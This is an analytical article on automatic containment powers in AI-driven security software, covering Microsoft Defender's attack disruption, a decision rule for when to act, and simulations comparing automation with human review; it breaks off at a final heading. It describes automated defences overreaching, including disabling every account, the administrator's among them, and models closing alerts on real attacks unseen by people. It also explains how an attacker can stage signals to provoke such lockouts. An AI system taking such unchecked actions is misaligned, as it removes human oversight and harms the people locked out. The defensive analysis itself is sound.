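# Automatic emergency powers for AI-controlled security systems: expiry, notification and overreaction

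## Automatic emergency powers and the choice between speed and human control

An automatic emergency power is authority that someone gives a system in advance to restrict others immediately, without approval for each action. Companies give such powers to the software that guards their networks, and an AI model's judgement now often triggers them. The idea predates AI and is also used outside computing. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall past a set threshold, and legislatures pass emergency laws that expire unless renewed. In each case, people give up some control in advance because they expect to have no time to exercise it later.

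Suppose that at 3 a.m. a company's monitoring software detects that a laptop in the accounts department has begun copying files from a shared server and sending them to an address abroad. An AI model estimates a 90 per cent probability of an intrusion. Nobody is on duty, and the on-call engineer would need about half an hour to wake up, log in and make sense of the alert. The software can either wait for her or act without her.

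Acting here means containment, which is any measure that limits what a suspected attacker can reach. Suspending the accountant's user account or blocking the one foreign address would count. Isolation is more drastic, because the software cuts the laptop off from nearly all communication. A lockdown restricts a whole site, building or network, which in this case might mean every machine in the office. The head of security may have approved isolation months earlier within stated limits, such as laptops only and no more than five in a night. Isolation is then a pre-authorised action, and a person is accountable for it even though nobody chose it that night.

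Now suppose the accountant was working late in a hotel and the copying was a backup. The isolation was then a wrongful action, a measure against something that was not a threat. Overreaction, a separate fault, is a response that does more harm than it prevents. It can also happen with a real intruder, for example if the software shuts down a hospital's network because of one infected laptop. A system's precision is the share of its actions that are taken against real threats. At a precision of 90 per cent, one action in ten is wrongful, but precision does not measure how much harm that action does.

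Much of the harm depends on how the measure ends. A measure with an expiry ends at a set time unless someone renews it by making a fresh decision to continue. Without an expiry, the laptop stays cut off until somebody remembers it. A notice tells named people what the software did, why, when the measure ends and how to undo it. Without one, an accountant who finds a dead connection will probably think the hotel's network is at fault.

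### Three places for a human

The company can involve its engineer at one of three stages. Under prior approval, the software prepares the isolation and waits for her to agree. Under a veto, it acts unless she stops it first, or it acts and she can reverse it. Under later review, it acts, and once the isolation is over, people examine the record to correct the settings or make amends.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes limits for generative models that build, defend and test software. It sorts security actions onto a five-level scale that closely matches these places. "Approved autonomy" requires a person to approve each action explicitly, which engineers call having a human in the loop. "Bounded autonomy" lets the machine act alone within a pre-authorised range of reversible actions with bounded consequences, while a person can veto or halt in real time and audits a sample afterwards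 (on the loop). At "full autonomy", people learn of the action afterwards or not at all (out of the loop). The paper adapts the scale from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

That scheme depends heavily on whether an action is reversible. If nobody can undo an action, the value of a human veto depends on how much warning the human gets beforehand. Isolating a laptop is technically reversible, since one command restores the connection, but the accountant can't recover the night she lost. The scheme's top level seems too coarse because it groups people who learn of an action afterwards with people who never learn of it, and only the first group can correct anything.

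Prior approval delays the response by half an hour in the 3 a.m. case. It looks like the safest of the three places for human control, but it sometimes adds little protection, because people tend to favour automated suggestions and discount contrary information even when it is correct. *Assume autonomy*, an opinion piece in Computer Weekly, calls the disengaged analyst who approves decisions without context an operational liability. Volume makes this worse because, as Canale (2026) argues in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a detection team runs out of analysts' attention before it runs out of computing power.

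The veto has its own weakness, because the person holding it may react too slowly. The human-factors standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns that users cannot sustain awareness of a system's state passively, and that less active involvement may lead to longer response times in an emergency. The warning concerns people who operate aviation systems, so applying it to network security is an inference, but it seems a fair one because an engineer asleep beside her phone is not actively involved either.

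*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on alert screening, concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical operations. Analysts still supply context and recognise new kinds of threat that lie outside a model's training data. That conclusion leaves room for software to take one reversible step before a person decides what follows. Computer Weekly takes a similar position, with four conditions for automatic defence: knowledge of the asset and its dependencies, tight scope, quick reversal, and an explanation of why the system acted.

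### How fast intruders move

Requiring prior approval would do little harm if intruders were slow. The security company Palo Alto Networks investigates break-ins for clients through its response team, Unit 42, and its *Incident Response Report* (2026) tracks the time from initial compromise to confirmed data theft. The quickest quarter of intrusions reached theft in 72 minutes in 2025, compared with 285 minutes in 2024. The median was two days.

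The company's announcement of 17 February, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), is less precise. It says attackers needed 72 minutes "in the fastest cases", four times faster than the year before, but the report's figure covers the fastest quarter of intrusions. The "four times" may also exaggerate the change, since the share of incidents that reached theft in under an hour rose only from 19 to 22 per cent. Both sets of numbers are consistent if 72 minutes is the cut-off for the fastest quarter. In 2024 the fast group made up slightly less than a quarter of intrusions, so the cut-off fell among much slower ones. A shift of a few percentage points was then enough to lower it by three and a half hours. The more stable finding is that about one intrusion in five ended in theft within an hour in both years.

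According to the methodology in its PDF edition, Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 750 cases between October 2024 and September 2025. The sample is biased towards larger organisations with more mature security, and the team emphasised cases that reveal emerging trends. Intrusions that a company stopped without outside help are presumably missing. Palo Alto Networks also sells automated defence, and its report advises clients to assign "explicit authority for automated containment actions", which amounts to pre-authorising them. This commercial interest is a reason to read the figures closely, but they hold up if interpreted modestly.

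The engineer on call has less than the full 72 minutes, because that count starts when the intruder gets in and her half hour of reading starts only when the software raises the alert. If the alert comes 45 minutes into one of these fast intrusions, the data are gone before she has finished reading. Intruders spread to other systems even sooner than they steal data. According to CrowdStrike (2026), another security vendor, criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their point of entry to a second system.

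### When acting at once pays

The choice between waiting and acting comes down to a comparison of two expected losses. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, a the loss per minute of an unchecked attack, and D the number of minutes until a human would act. Let c be the cost per minute of isolation and T the number of minutes that a wrongful isolation lasts. If the software waits and the threat is real, the attack runs for D minutes, so waiting has an expected cost of p·a·D. If the software acts and there was no threat, the isolation runs for T minutes to no purpose, so acting has an expected cost of (1−p)·c·T. Acting at once pays if

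p·a·D > (1−p)·c·T.

If p = 0.9, a = $500 and D = 30 minutes, the left side is 0.9 × 500 × 30 = $13,500. For a laptop whose isolation costs $20 a minute, the right side is 0.1 × 20 × T, or $2 for every minute of T. Acting at once is then the worse choice only if a wrongful isolation lasts more than 6,750 minutes, which is over four and a half days. For a shared server that many people depend on, with c = $2,000, the right side grows by $200 a minute and the limit is 67.5 minutes.

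The evidence and the loss from the attack are the same in both cases. Only the harm from being wrong differs, and it reduces how long an error can be tolerated from days to about an hour. The decision to act should therefore include an expiry. Without one, T has no upper limit, and nobody can calculate the right side of the inequality. A 60-minute expiry on the server guarantees that T stays below 67.5 minutes.

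The limit also moves quickly with p:

| Probability that the threat is real | Longest tolerable wrongful isolation, laptop | Longest tolerable wrongful isolation, server |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 750 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 0.9 | 6,750 minutes | 67.5 minutes |
| 0.99 | 74,250 minutes | 742.5 minutes |

If a model gives alerts a score of 0.99 but is right only nine times in ten, using that score as p would therefore justify isolations eleven times as long as they should be. A model's score is a fair value for p only if about that share of past alerts with the same score turned out to be real.

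The same inequality gives the confidence needed for a given T. Suppose nobody looks at the isolated machine until the day shift arrives at 9 a.m., six hours later. Isolating the laptop is then justified if p is above roughly one third, but isolating the server requires a p of about 0.98. With a working veto, where the engineer gets up and can clear an innocent machine within the same 30 minutes she would need to stop a real attack, T equals D and the server's threshold falls to 0.8. In practice T will tend to be longer than D, because it takes more evidence to declare a machine clean than to pull it off the network.

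Researchers have used rules of this kind for years. *Autonomic Intrusion Response in Distributed Computing using Big Data* (2018) selects responses by expected utility, and its inputs include the chance that a response will work, whereas the inequality above assumes that it will. The main difficulty is getting accurate inputs. *Survivor* (2019), a system that picks the least disruptive response to an intrusion, uses labels such as "low" and "high" instead of money values, on the assumption that accurate asset values and records of past intrusions are unavailable. Such labels would still distinguish the laptop from the server, but they could not produce a limit of 67.5 minutes.

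The $500 a minute is an assumption, but not an extravagant one. In a worked example, *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) assumes one attack a month on each protected system and calculates a monthly cost of $480 if containment takes one minute and $12,905 if it takes ten. The difference averages more than $1,200 for each of the ten minutes. However, the paper treats the loss in the first minute as negligible, so the damage in its model accelerates. Where damage accelerates, a constant value of a understates the cost of a long delay.

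### What the rule leaves out

The inequality charges for isolation only when the threat turns out to be false. A compromised server that is offline costs its users just as much as an innocent one. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) counts this properly: its cost function adds a machine's availability rating at every time step for which a defence shuts the machine off, whether or not an attack is under way, and half that rating if the defence only restricts its connections. (The half is the paper's working assumption. For a server whose whole use is to answer other machines, it looks too low.)

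Including this cost barely changes the result for the laptop but reverses it for the server. If the engineer would isolate the same machine herself after 30 minutes, and repair takes equally long either way, acting at once adds 30 minutes of isolation to a real incident, and the left side becomes p·(a−c)·D. The laptop's limit falls from 6,750 minutes to 6,480. On the server, early isolation prevents $15,000 of damage but causes $60,000 of lost service, so it is not worthwhile even if the server is certainly compromised. In that case, early isolation would be worthwhile only if 30 minutes of unchecked spread would lengthen the later outage by more than 22.5 minutes. That is plausible for an attack that spreads quickly, but someone has to estimate the extra outage, and the simple rule doesn't show that this estimate is needed.

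An attack can also resume at expiry. With p = 0.9, nine in ten isolations contain a real intruder, who regains access when the timer restores the connection. A short expiry on the server is safe only if a person reliably arrives before it runs out, to clean the machine or renew the measure. Choosing an expiry time therefore means weighing this risk against the harm of a long mistaken isolation.

The rule also doesn't account for many errors happening at once, because it evaluates each isolation as if it were the only one. A hundred isolations at p = 0.9 should produce about ten mistakes, which a help desk can handle if they fall on different days. But mistakes with a common cause tend to happen together. A routine software update that resembles an attack will look the same on every machine that receives it, and the security software may isolate all of them within minutes. The harm per machine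 then rises too, since losing one server matters much more when its backup is also offline.

Finally, p depends partly on the rule itself, because attackers respond to it. In *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016), the defender chooses alarm thresholds on the assumption that the attacker will respond in the most damaging way, and minimises the sum of that damage, the cost of false alarms and the cost of changing the thresholds. An attacker who wants disruption can also set off the alarm on purpose. On the figures above, an attack costs the server's owner $500 a minute and isolation costs $2,000, so an attacker who can fake the signs of an intrusion does four times as much damage by triggering isolation as by carrying out the attack.

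## Microsoft Defender's automatic isolation of computers and accounts

Microsoft Defender, Microsoft's security software for companies, has a feature called automatic attack disruption that can cut a computer off from the network or suspend an employee's account without asking anyone at the company first. In October 2023 Microsoft announced that customers only had to connect their devices to Defender to get the feature, which was on by default, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Defender Brings Automated Attack Disruption to Endpoints* (2023).

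The default affects who has authorised the action. In the 3 a.m. example, the head of security approved isolation months earlier and set its limits. If a company installs Defender and never opens the settings, Microsoft has chosen the limits and the company has consented only by not objecting.

Even an administrator who opens the settings could misread them. The administrator picks an automation level for each group of devices, which determines whether Defender applies fixes automatically or waits for approval. Microsoft notes that attack disruption still acts without manual approval on groups set to the "Semi" level. To prevent this, the administrator has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft advises only for a limited number of devices.

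### From signals to an action

Attack disruption works on incidents, which are groups of related alerts, whereas ordinary antivirus software blocks single items that it recognises, such as a known malicious file. Microsoft describes three stages. Defender first correlates signals from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident. An odd sign-in, a new mail-forwarding rule and a burst of file changes might each have an innocent explanation, but all three from one account within ten minutes probably don't. Defender then works out which devices and accounts the attacker controls and is using to spread, and finally acts against them.

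Microsoft says several kinds of AI model contribute to the verdict: graph models (which represent the links between accounts and machines), boosted decision trees (which add up the results of many small rules), neural networks and small language models. It trains them on data from its own products, on threat intelligence and on past incidents at customers. Microsoft tests each new detector in an audit mode, then deploys it in steps. Staff are on call around the clock in case of anomalous behaviour.

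Microsoft explains how Defender chooses an action mostly through examples. If an intruder is using a stolen account, containing the account may be enough, because the intruder can then no longer reach other systems. If malicious code is already running on a computer, Defender isolates the computer. Microsoft argues that acting against the account would not be enough in that case, since the code could still steal passwords, contact its operator and prepare further stages of the attack from that machine.

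### Four measures and how they end

Device containment makes the company's other computers that run Defender block all traffic to and from the suspect computer, without acting on the suspect computer itself. It therefore works even if the suspect computer doesn't run Defender. If Defender has not yet catalogued that computer, the others can block its network address. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, the block can take up to five minutes to reach all of them.

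Staff who contain a device manually get a warning if another machine is using the same address, or if the device is a router that others need for their connection. When containment is automatic, no one is there to act on a warning, so the software has to recognise the router itself. Microsoft says Defender identifies the role of a critical device and applies a matching policy.

In device isolation, Defender runs on the suspect computer and blocks nearly all of its traffic, but keeps open a channel to Microsoft's security service. Staff have been able to isolate machines by hand for years. The automatic version has been in preview, or trial release, since May 2026. *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, a technical analysis by trackr.live, compares isolation with containment using the example of a compromised laptop in a coffee shop. Isolation works anywhere, but containment does nothing useful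 in the coffee shop because no neighbouring machine runs the company's Defender.

Defender can only isolate a computer that is switched on. If a laptop is offline when the order goes out, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, so an employee could lose her connection on Thursday because of something that happened on Monday.

User containment restricts an account instead of a machine. The company's identity system still accepts the account, but computers running Defender reject the kinds of connection that intruders use to spread, and they end any remote sessions the account has open. Account disabling suspends the account itself. Many companies keep their accounts in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of users and permissions. Defender disables these accounts through the domain controllers, the servers that check sign-ins. If the company also copies its accounts to Microsoft's cloud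 directory, attack disruption disables the cloud account too.

| Measure | What enforces it | Documented end |
|---|---|---|
| Device containment | Other computers running Defender | None; an operator must release the device |
| Automatic device isolation | The isolated computer | "Time-limited", but Microsoft gives no length |
| User containment | Computers running Defender | Automatic, within five days |
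| Account disabling | The identity system | None; an operator must enable the account |

Only user containment has a published duration, which is five days. That is 7,200 minutes, almost ten times what the decision rule allowed for a wrongful isolation of the shared server, even at 99 per cent certainty. Five days may be acceptable for an ordinary employee's account, particularly as some work can continue, but it is a long time for an account that runs the company's backups.

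Automatic isolation expires, but Microsoft appears not to have published how long it lasts. Microsoft's release notes call the action time-limited, and its description of a customer case mentions a built-in auto-release mechanism, but neither gives a period. The trade press coverage doesn't give one either. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* refers to "a defined window", and *Preview*, in the German magazine IT-Administrator, uses the same expression. VPN Central's *Microsoft Defender can now automatically isolate compromised devices during active attacks* repeats "time-limited" from Microsoft's documentation on device responses.

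Customers need to know how long isolation lasts so they can plan. If a laptop goes offline on Friday evening, the company's security staff should know whether it will reconnect on Saturday with the intruder's software still on it, or stay offline until Monday with an innocent employee locked out. An intruder who knew the period could wait it out, which is a reason for keeping the period secret, but Microsoft publishes the five days for user containment, so secrecy can't be its general policy. It also publishes how long an isolation order is retried and how long a release script stays valid, both three days.

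A configurable time limit on isolation is feasible. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* documents an automation for the same task that has a setting for how long isolation lasts. By contrast, when staff isolate a machine by hand through Defender, the isolation does not expire, and the security company Attic Security reminds its customers that they must reverse it explicitly.

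Account disabling can also end by accident. Some companies use personnel software that regularly checks that every active employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that such software could reactivate an account that Defender has just disabled, while the attack is still going on. How long the account stays disabled would then depend on the software's schedule.

### 128 seconds at QNET

Microsoft has published one detailed case of automatic isolation, at QNET, a direct-selling company with staff in many countries and a small security team. A user there opened a malicious file, which started mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program that attackers often misuse to run code from the internet. The program contacted an address the attacker controlled and fetched a second piece of malware.

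In Microsoft's timeline, that second piece began to run at 09:23:20, and two separate detection engines raised alerts within the same second. Defender correlated the alerts and found a single affected machine, with malicious code already running and no sign of spread. On that basis it selected isolation at 09:25:02, started the procedure at 09:25:16 and finished at 09:25:28. The whole response took 128 seconds, 102 to reach the decision and 26 to carry it out. Microsoft reports no further malicious activity on the machine and no attempt to reach others.

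The 128 seconds are counted from the first alert, which came after the attack had begun. Microsoft's timeline places the opening of the file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker had between three and a half and 55 minutes before isolation. (A separate list of techniques in the same account puts that step at about 09:23:20, which would make it two minutes.) According to trackr.live, Microsoft's 2023 launch post described an earlier ransomware attack that Defender blocked about 30 minutes after it started. Because the two figures are counted from different points, they do not show a fourteenfold improvement.

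Microsoft also claims that isolation came before the second piece of software could establish persistence, meaning the ability to survive a restart. Yet its own timeline records preparation for persistence before 09:22 and "user-level persistence behavior" at 09:23:20. Microsoft may mean that the attempt had started but not succeeded. That would be consistent with the timeline, but it is a weaker claim than the summary suggests.

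Microsoft writes only that waiting for a person to act "could have been the difference" between containment and stolen passwords, which is plausible given how quickly intruders move. It also quotes QNET's group chief information officer, who values the more modest benefit that his team can now look for the cause with the situation already under control. Microsoft doesn't say when an analyst first looked at the machine, how long it stayed offline, or whether a person or the timer released it, so readers can't judge how much disruption the isolation caused.

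A permanent block on all outbound connections from mshta.exe might have made the emergency action unnecessary. Microsoft began recommending this block to customers in March 2026, saying that it prevents the download of further malicious software. With the block in place, the attack would probably have failed at its first download, and nobody would have lost a connection. The traces at QNET resemble a ClickFix attack, in which a deceptive web page persuades someone to run a command. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) attributes 12.8 per cent of the intrusions that Defender observed in the year to June 2026 to such attacks, which makes them common enough to justify a permanent rule.

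### What 99 per cent precision covers

Microsoft's main assurance against wrongful actions is its statement that Defender maintains a confidence level of 99 per cent or higher for containment actions, based on real production data. Microsoft defines confidence as the precision of its detectors, so at most about 1 in 100 actions would be wrongful. This is a demanding standard for software that acts alone.

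trackr.live treats the 99 per cent as a design target, and stresses that Microsoft has published no false-positive rate for the wider deployment. That seems slightly too sceptical, because Microsoft does say that the figure comes from production data. But it has not published the number of actions behind the figure or the results for individual detectors, and nothing in its description mentions an outside audit. It also grades its own detectors. To decide whether an alert was right, it combines machine-learning outputs, correlation across products and classification by experts. If the correlation misreads some unusual but harmless activity, the grading could repeat the mistake and count it as a success.

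An average over all customers is also a poor guide to any one of them. Administrators at a software firm may spend all day signing in to other people's machines, as an intruder would. An office where nobody does that will probably see fewer mistakes.

The larger gap is that the 99 per cent figure does not measure how many devices or accounts each mistake affects. Microsoft evaluates each "detector hit", and one hit can lead to action against several devices or accounts. If 297 of 300 hits correctly isolate one laptop each, and the other three wrongly cut off 100 machines each, Defender has restricted 597 machines, 300 of them wrongly. Precision is then 99 per cent by hit but about 50 per cent by machine. This example is extreme, but it is consistent with the 99 per cent figure.

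Microsoft recommends that customers contain no more than 100 devices at a time for performance reasons, since every other computer has to keep track of the blocked ones. This advice appears in instructions for containing devices by hand, and it doesn't limit the harm from an automatic mistake. A count of devices can also understate how many systems a measure affects. If staff isolate a server that hosts virtual machines with Microsoft's Hyper-V software, every virtual machine on it goes offline too.

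Precision is even harder to define for a newer extension called predictive shielding, which Microsoft designed to restrict accounts that an attacker seems likely to use next. The version that contains users left preview in March 2026. It restricts users less than ordinary user containment does, because it blocks new sessions without ending existing ones. But when Defender restricts an account and no attack on it follows, the record looks the same whether the restriction worked or was unnecessary. Microsoft's explanation of the 99 per cent figure does not cover how it would count such a case.

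### Critical servers and exclusions

Defender restricts some machines less severely than others. Domain controllers are the clearest example, because a company's sign-ins depend on them, which also makes them attractive to attackers. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) calls them the backbone of a company's own network and explains that intruders look for a central machine connected to many others so they can spread ransomware as widely as possible. Fully isolating a domain controller would stop the intruder but could also lock out much of the workforce.

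Defender therefore blocks only specific ports (the numbered channels that different services use), and only in certain directions, while the server keeps working. It does the same for DNS servers, which translate names into network addresses, and DHCP servers, which assign those addresses. Automatic isolation applies only to employees' workstations. This design is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which cutting off a busy server half an hour early cost more than the attack. It depends on Defender correctly identifying critical machines, and trackr.live advises companies to check that the right ones carry the "critical asset" label.

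Customers can exempt a device, account or network address from automatic action. They can also use selective isolation, which keeps named programs or destinations reachable on a machine that is otherwise cut off. According to trackr.live, automatic isolation follows a company's selective isolation rules whenever it has defined them. Automatic isolation may therefore follow rules written years ago for occasional manual use, and a broad list of exceptions could let an intruder keep communicating from the isolated machine.

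trackr.live suggests exempting machines whose users cannot tolerate even a rare mistake, such as a tablet in an operating theatre or a trader's workstation, and says the business side should sign the list. Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken protection. Both positions are reasonable, but an exemption permanently removes the automatic defence to avoid a short interruption that may never happen. If organisations could set isolation to expire after ten minutes, that would suit the operating theatre better than no protection. In May 2026 Microsoft released a preview of Selective Response Actions, which lets organisations tailor high-impact actions on their most important systems and may fill part of this gap.

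### Release and notice

Security staff can reverse any automatic action after it takes effect. The process described in Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* looks easy. The operator clicks on the contained device or suspended user and chooses to release it.

Staff can't always undo these actions easily. Releasing a contained user requires the Global Administrator role, which is highly privileged and which Microsoft advises companies to reserve for emergencies, so a junior analyst on the night shift presumably doesn't have it. An isolated computer can also lose the connection staff need to release it. Microsoft warns that this happens to computers that send all their traffic through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel to the company's network, and that computers behind some web proxies may not recover from isolation. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the timer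 for automatic release runs on the computer or in Microsoft's cloud, so it is unclear whether the release would still work on such a computer.

If an isolated computer stops responding, an administrator can download a script that forces its release from isolation. Each script works on one device for three days, and only on certain updated versions of Windows. Someone also has to get the script onto the computer, which has no network connection.

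Defender notifies security staff of a disrupted attack in several places, but they must be looking at the right page to see most of these notices. A yellow banner appears at the top of the incident's page, with an "Attack Disruption" tag. A diagram of the incident marks each disabled account and contained device, and a separate page, the Action Center, keeps a history. Staff who subscribe to email notifications of incidents also see the tag there. Since April 2026, a preview feature has also shown whether a measure is still active. The items that Microsoft lists do not include the time at which a measure will end.

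The person at the isolated computer learns much less. On Windows, a message says that the computer is being isolated from the network, but Microsoft's description of it includes no end time or contact. On macOS and Linux no message appears, so the user finds only that the connection has failed. Microsoft describes no message for someone whose account Defender has disabled. Staff who isolate a machine by hand can leave Outlook and Teams working so that they can write to its user. During an automatic isolation, those apps keep working only if the company defined such an exception beforehand.

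### When analysts mistake the defence for the attack

*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes an incident in the spring of 2025 in which poor notice caused harm. The research paper examines what happens when automatic containment itself disrupts a company. Marcio Enriquez is a student at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals and published the paper on 12 May 2026.

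CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) recounts that the incident began with an ordinary phishing message, which led an employee to enter a password on a fraudulent website. Defender detected this and within minutes disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several of the organisation's devices. The security analysts saw restrictions appearing on one machine after another, mistook this for an intruder spreading through the network, and escalated it as an emergency to the security leadership. Further investigation showed that Defender had imposed the restrictions to contain the phishing attack.

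The threat was real, so the action counts as a success towards Microsoft's 99 per cent, and Enriquez credits Defender with interrupting the threat quickly. The harm came afterwards, because people lacked one piece of information. A single incident at an unnamed organisation can't show how often such confusion occurs. But these were security analysts, whose work includes reading Defender's alerts, and an employee with a dead connection is far less likely to guess the cause.

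Microsoft has since made it easier to check whether Defender is responsible, adding a searchable table of disruption events in July 2025 and the status display in April 2026. Nothing indicates that this incident prompted either. Both should help an analyst who already suspects Defender, but the analysts in 2025 suspected an intruder and would first have had to think of checking Defender.

### Provoking the defence on purpose

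Enriquez also tested whether an attacker could cause such a disruption deliberately. He built a test network with 18 user accounts and simulated an intruder's activity across several of them until Defender detected an attack with high confidence. Defender then disabled all 18 accounts in Active Directory, including that of the domain administrator, who could have restored the others. Enriquez reports that the domain became inaccessible.

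CSO Online appears to be mistaken in presenting this as a danger of the new isolation feature. Isolation cuts off a computer and leaves accounts as they are, whereas the reported result is the disabling of accounts, which attack disruption has been able to do since 2023. The 2025 incident also happened about a year before the preview of automatic isolation. The finding therefore concerns a power that many companies already have switched on, and it is not direct evidence about isolating workstations.

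The test with 18 accounts shows that, in this configuration, no safeguard stopped Defender from disabling the last administrator's account. The simulated intruder did operate through several accounts, and Defender was right to treat those as compromised. But a rule that always leaves one administrator's account working would have changed the outcome, regardless of how many verdicts were correct. The test doesn't show that a company with 20,000 employees would lose all of its accounts, since the attacker would have to produce convincing signs of an attack on a much larger scale.

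The result also shows that Defender's gentler treatment of critical systems is inconsistent. Defender keeps a domain controller running because so much depends on it, but much also depends on the administrator's account, and a domain controller is of little use if nobody with authority can sign in to it. In 2023 Microsoft promoted user containment as working regardless of an account's privilege level. This makes sense because attackers seek out powerful accounts and sometimes create dormant ones for later use. Privileged accounts therefore most need containing, even though losing them does the most damage.

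An intruder who provokes Defender in this way can get other people's accounts disabled, though he may control only a few ordinary accounts and have no right to disable others himself. Defender has that right and acts on evidence that he can supply. That is enough if his aim is disruption, as in the earlier example where faking an intrusion did four times the damage of a real one. Johannes Ullrich, the dean of research at SANS, told CSO Online that attackers can also disrupt administrators' accounts to delay the response to something else. He considers such features most valuable to organisations with small security teams, and warns that they need careful tuning. Small teams are also the least likely to have time for that tuning.

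A detector with 99 per cent precision can still lock a company out when an attacker stages an attack to trigger it. The detection counts as correct because the attacker is real, so precision stays high. Enriquez calls for governance controls, safeguards that depend on an account's privileges, and system-wide limits.

Microsoft declined to comment on the paper to CSO Online. A spokesperson repeated its guidance to keep attack disruption enabled, saying that opting out materially increases risk and that even a few extra minutes can matter in a fast attack. Microsoft recommends "targeted, intentional configuration, not a blanket opt-out", and the spokesperson said customers can adjust automation by device group, exclude particular users, devices or addresses, and reverse automated responses at any time.

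The advice against switching the feature off is reasonable, since Enriquez's result doesn't justify leaving real intruders alone. However, the reply doesn't fully answer his finding, because an administrator must be able to sign in to reverse the feature's actions, and in the test network the domain administrator could not. Excluding one emergency account in advance would probably have solved that problem, but it would have left a very powerful account without automatic protection. A company could reduce that risk by keeping the account's password offline and raising an alarm whenever anyone uses the account, but it would have to set this up before the attack, and the default settings don't require it to.

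## Experiments comparing automatic containment with human review

Microsoft's account of QNET describes one attack that Defender stopped, but nobody can know how that attack would have gone if Defender had waited for an analyst. A simulation can run the same attacks with automatic containment and with human review. Canale did this and found that automatic containment was about three times as fast but stopped only about half as many attacks.

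### Seventy-three attacks on a simulated company

Canale simulated a company with 200 staff, 343 devices and about 415,000 logged events a day, modeled on systems that Google has described publicly. Canale mixed in 26 types of attack, such as stolen sessions and misuse of emergency access, along with harmless events that resemble attacks, such as nightly backups. The relevant run covered two simulated days. The detectors spent the first 12 hours learning what was normal, and 73 attacks began in the remaining 36 hours.

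Conventional detection software first read the events and combined weak signals about the same person or machine into 114 alerts. Of these, 65 were about real attacks, but often several were about the same attack, so they covered only 39 of the 73 attacks. The other 34 raised no alert, so no policy for responding to alerts could have stopped them.

A language model then received each alert, with up to 25 of the underlying events and some background, such as the person's role and usual working hours. It classified the alert as "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and gave a confidence score from 0 to 1. Canale tested two Google models, the cheap and fast Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the slower Gemini 4.

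A response simulator turned the verdicts into actions under three policies. Under the first, a person reviews every alert before anything happens, which amounts to prior approval. Under the second, the software immediately isolates whatever the model classifies as malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, closes the alerts it classifies as benign and leaves the rest to a person. The third policy is the same except that isolation requires a confidence of at least 0.95.

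| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Human reviews per day | Automatic actions per day | Wrongful actions per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 | None | Not given |
| Automatic, confidence 0.8 | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Automatic, confidence 0.95 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 14 | 1.3 |

The daily rates come from a small sample. Over a day and a half, 16 actions a day comes to about 24 isolations, three of them wrongful. The stricter policy made about 21, two of them wrongful. The apparent improvement from 2 to 1.3 wrongful isolations a day is therefore a difference of one isolation.

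No analyst took part either. The simulator drew each reviewer's delay at random from a distribution meant to represent working hours, so the 28.7-minute figure depends on that assumed distribution. It probably understates the delay at 3 a.m., when automatic action is most useful. Canale also doesn't explain why human review contained only 32 of the 39 detected attacks. Some reviews may have come after the simulation ended. Real analysts who read 76 alerts a day, over 30 of them false alarms, would also get tired and make mistakes, and the simulator, as described, doesn't account for that.

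### Why the faster policy stopped fewer attacks

The automatic policies let the model have something isolated or close an alert. Closing alerts caused most of the missed attacks, because no person sees a closed alert. On the same 73 attacks, flash-lite closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed evidence of an attack, and Gemini 4 closed 21. An attack that raises several alerts can still be caught after one is closed, but flash-lite closed every alert for 17 of the 39 detected attacks, and Gemini 4 did so for 12.

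The simulator's results appear to come from flash-lite, which left 33 alerts open, the same as the total of 24 isolations and nine human reviews under the automatic policy. Flash-lite also left at least one alert open for 22 attacks, and the policy contained 17 of them.

The two median times therefore describe different sets of attacks. The 17 that the automatic policy contained may have been the obvious ones, which a person might also have handled quickly. A fairer comparison would also count the damage from missed attacks. Assuming that every attack does the same damage per minute, that the medians are close to the averages, and that human review also caught the 17, human review allows 32 × 28.7 = 918 minutes of attack. The automatic policy allows 17 × 8.9 = 151 minutes, plus the duration of the 15 attacks that only human review caught. The automatic policy does more harm overall if those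 15 last longer than (918 − 151) / 15 ≈ 51 minutes on average. That seems likely for attacks that nobody is looking for, since the median intrusion in Unit 42's cases took two days to reach data theft.

A company could let the software isolate on a confident "malicious" verdict without also letting it close alerts. Every other alert would go to a person, including those the model calls benign. On the simulator's figures, this would keep the fast isolations and leave about 60 reviews a day. No detected attack would be dismissed without human review, but the two wrongful isolations a day would remain. Analysts would save little work, because most of the saving in the experiment came from letting the models close alerts, which removed about 90 per cent of the false alarms. The company would therefore give up mostly analysts' time, and only some speed, for the extra 15 attacks.

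Canale's own remedy is a set of fixed rules about which alerts the model may close. In the first version, the model could close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9. This recovered six of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had lost, but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

A fuller version combined better detection with a rule that sends high-risk alerts straight to analysts. Over three simulated runs, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's answer, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. On three fresh runs it lost four. Detection was the larger weakness. On the first three runs, the system caught 88 per cent of attacks of the types its rules were tuned on, but only 17 per cent of other types. The containment times in the table come from the arrangement in which the model judged every alert, so they don't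 apply to this version.

### Training and persuasion

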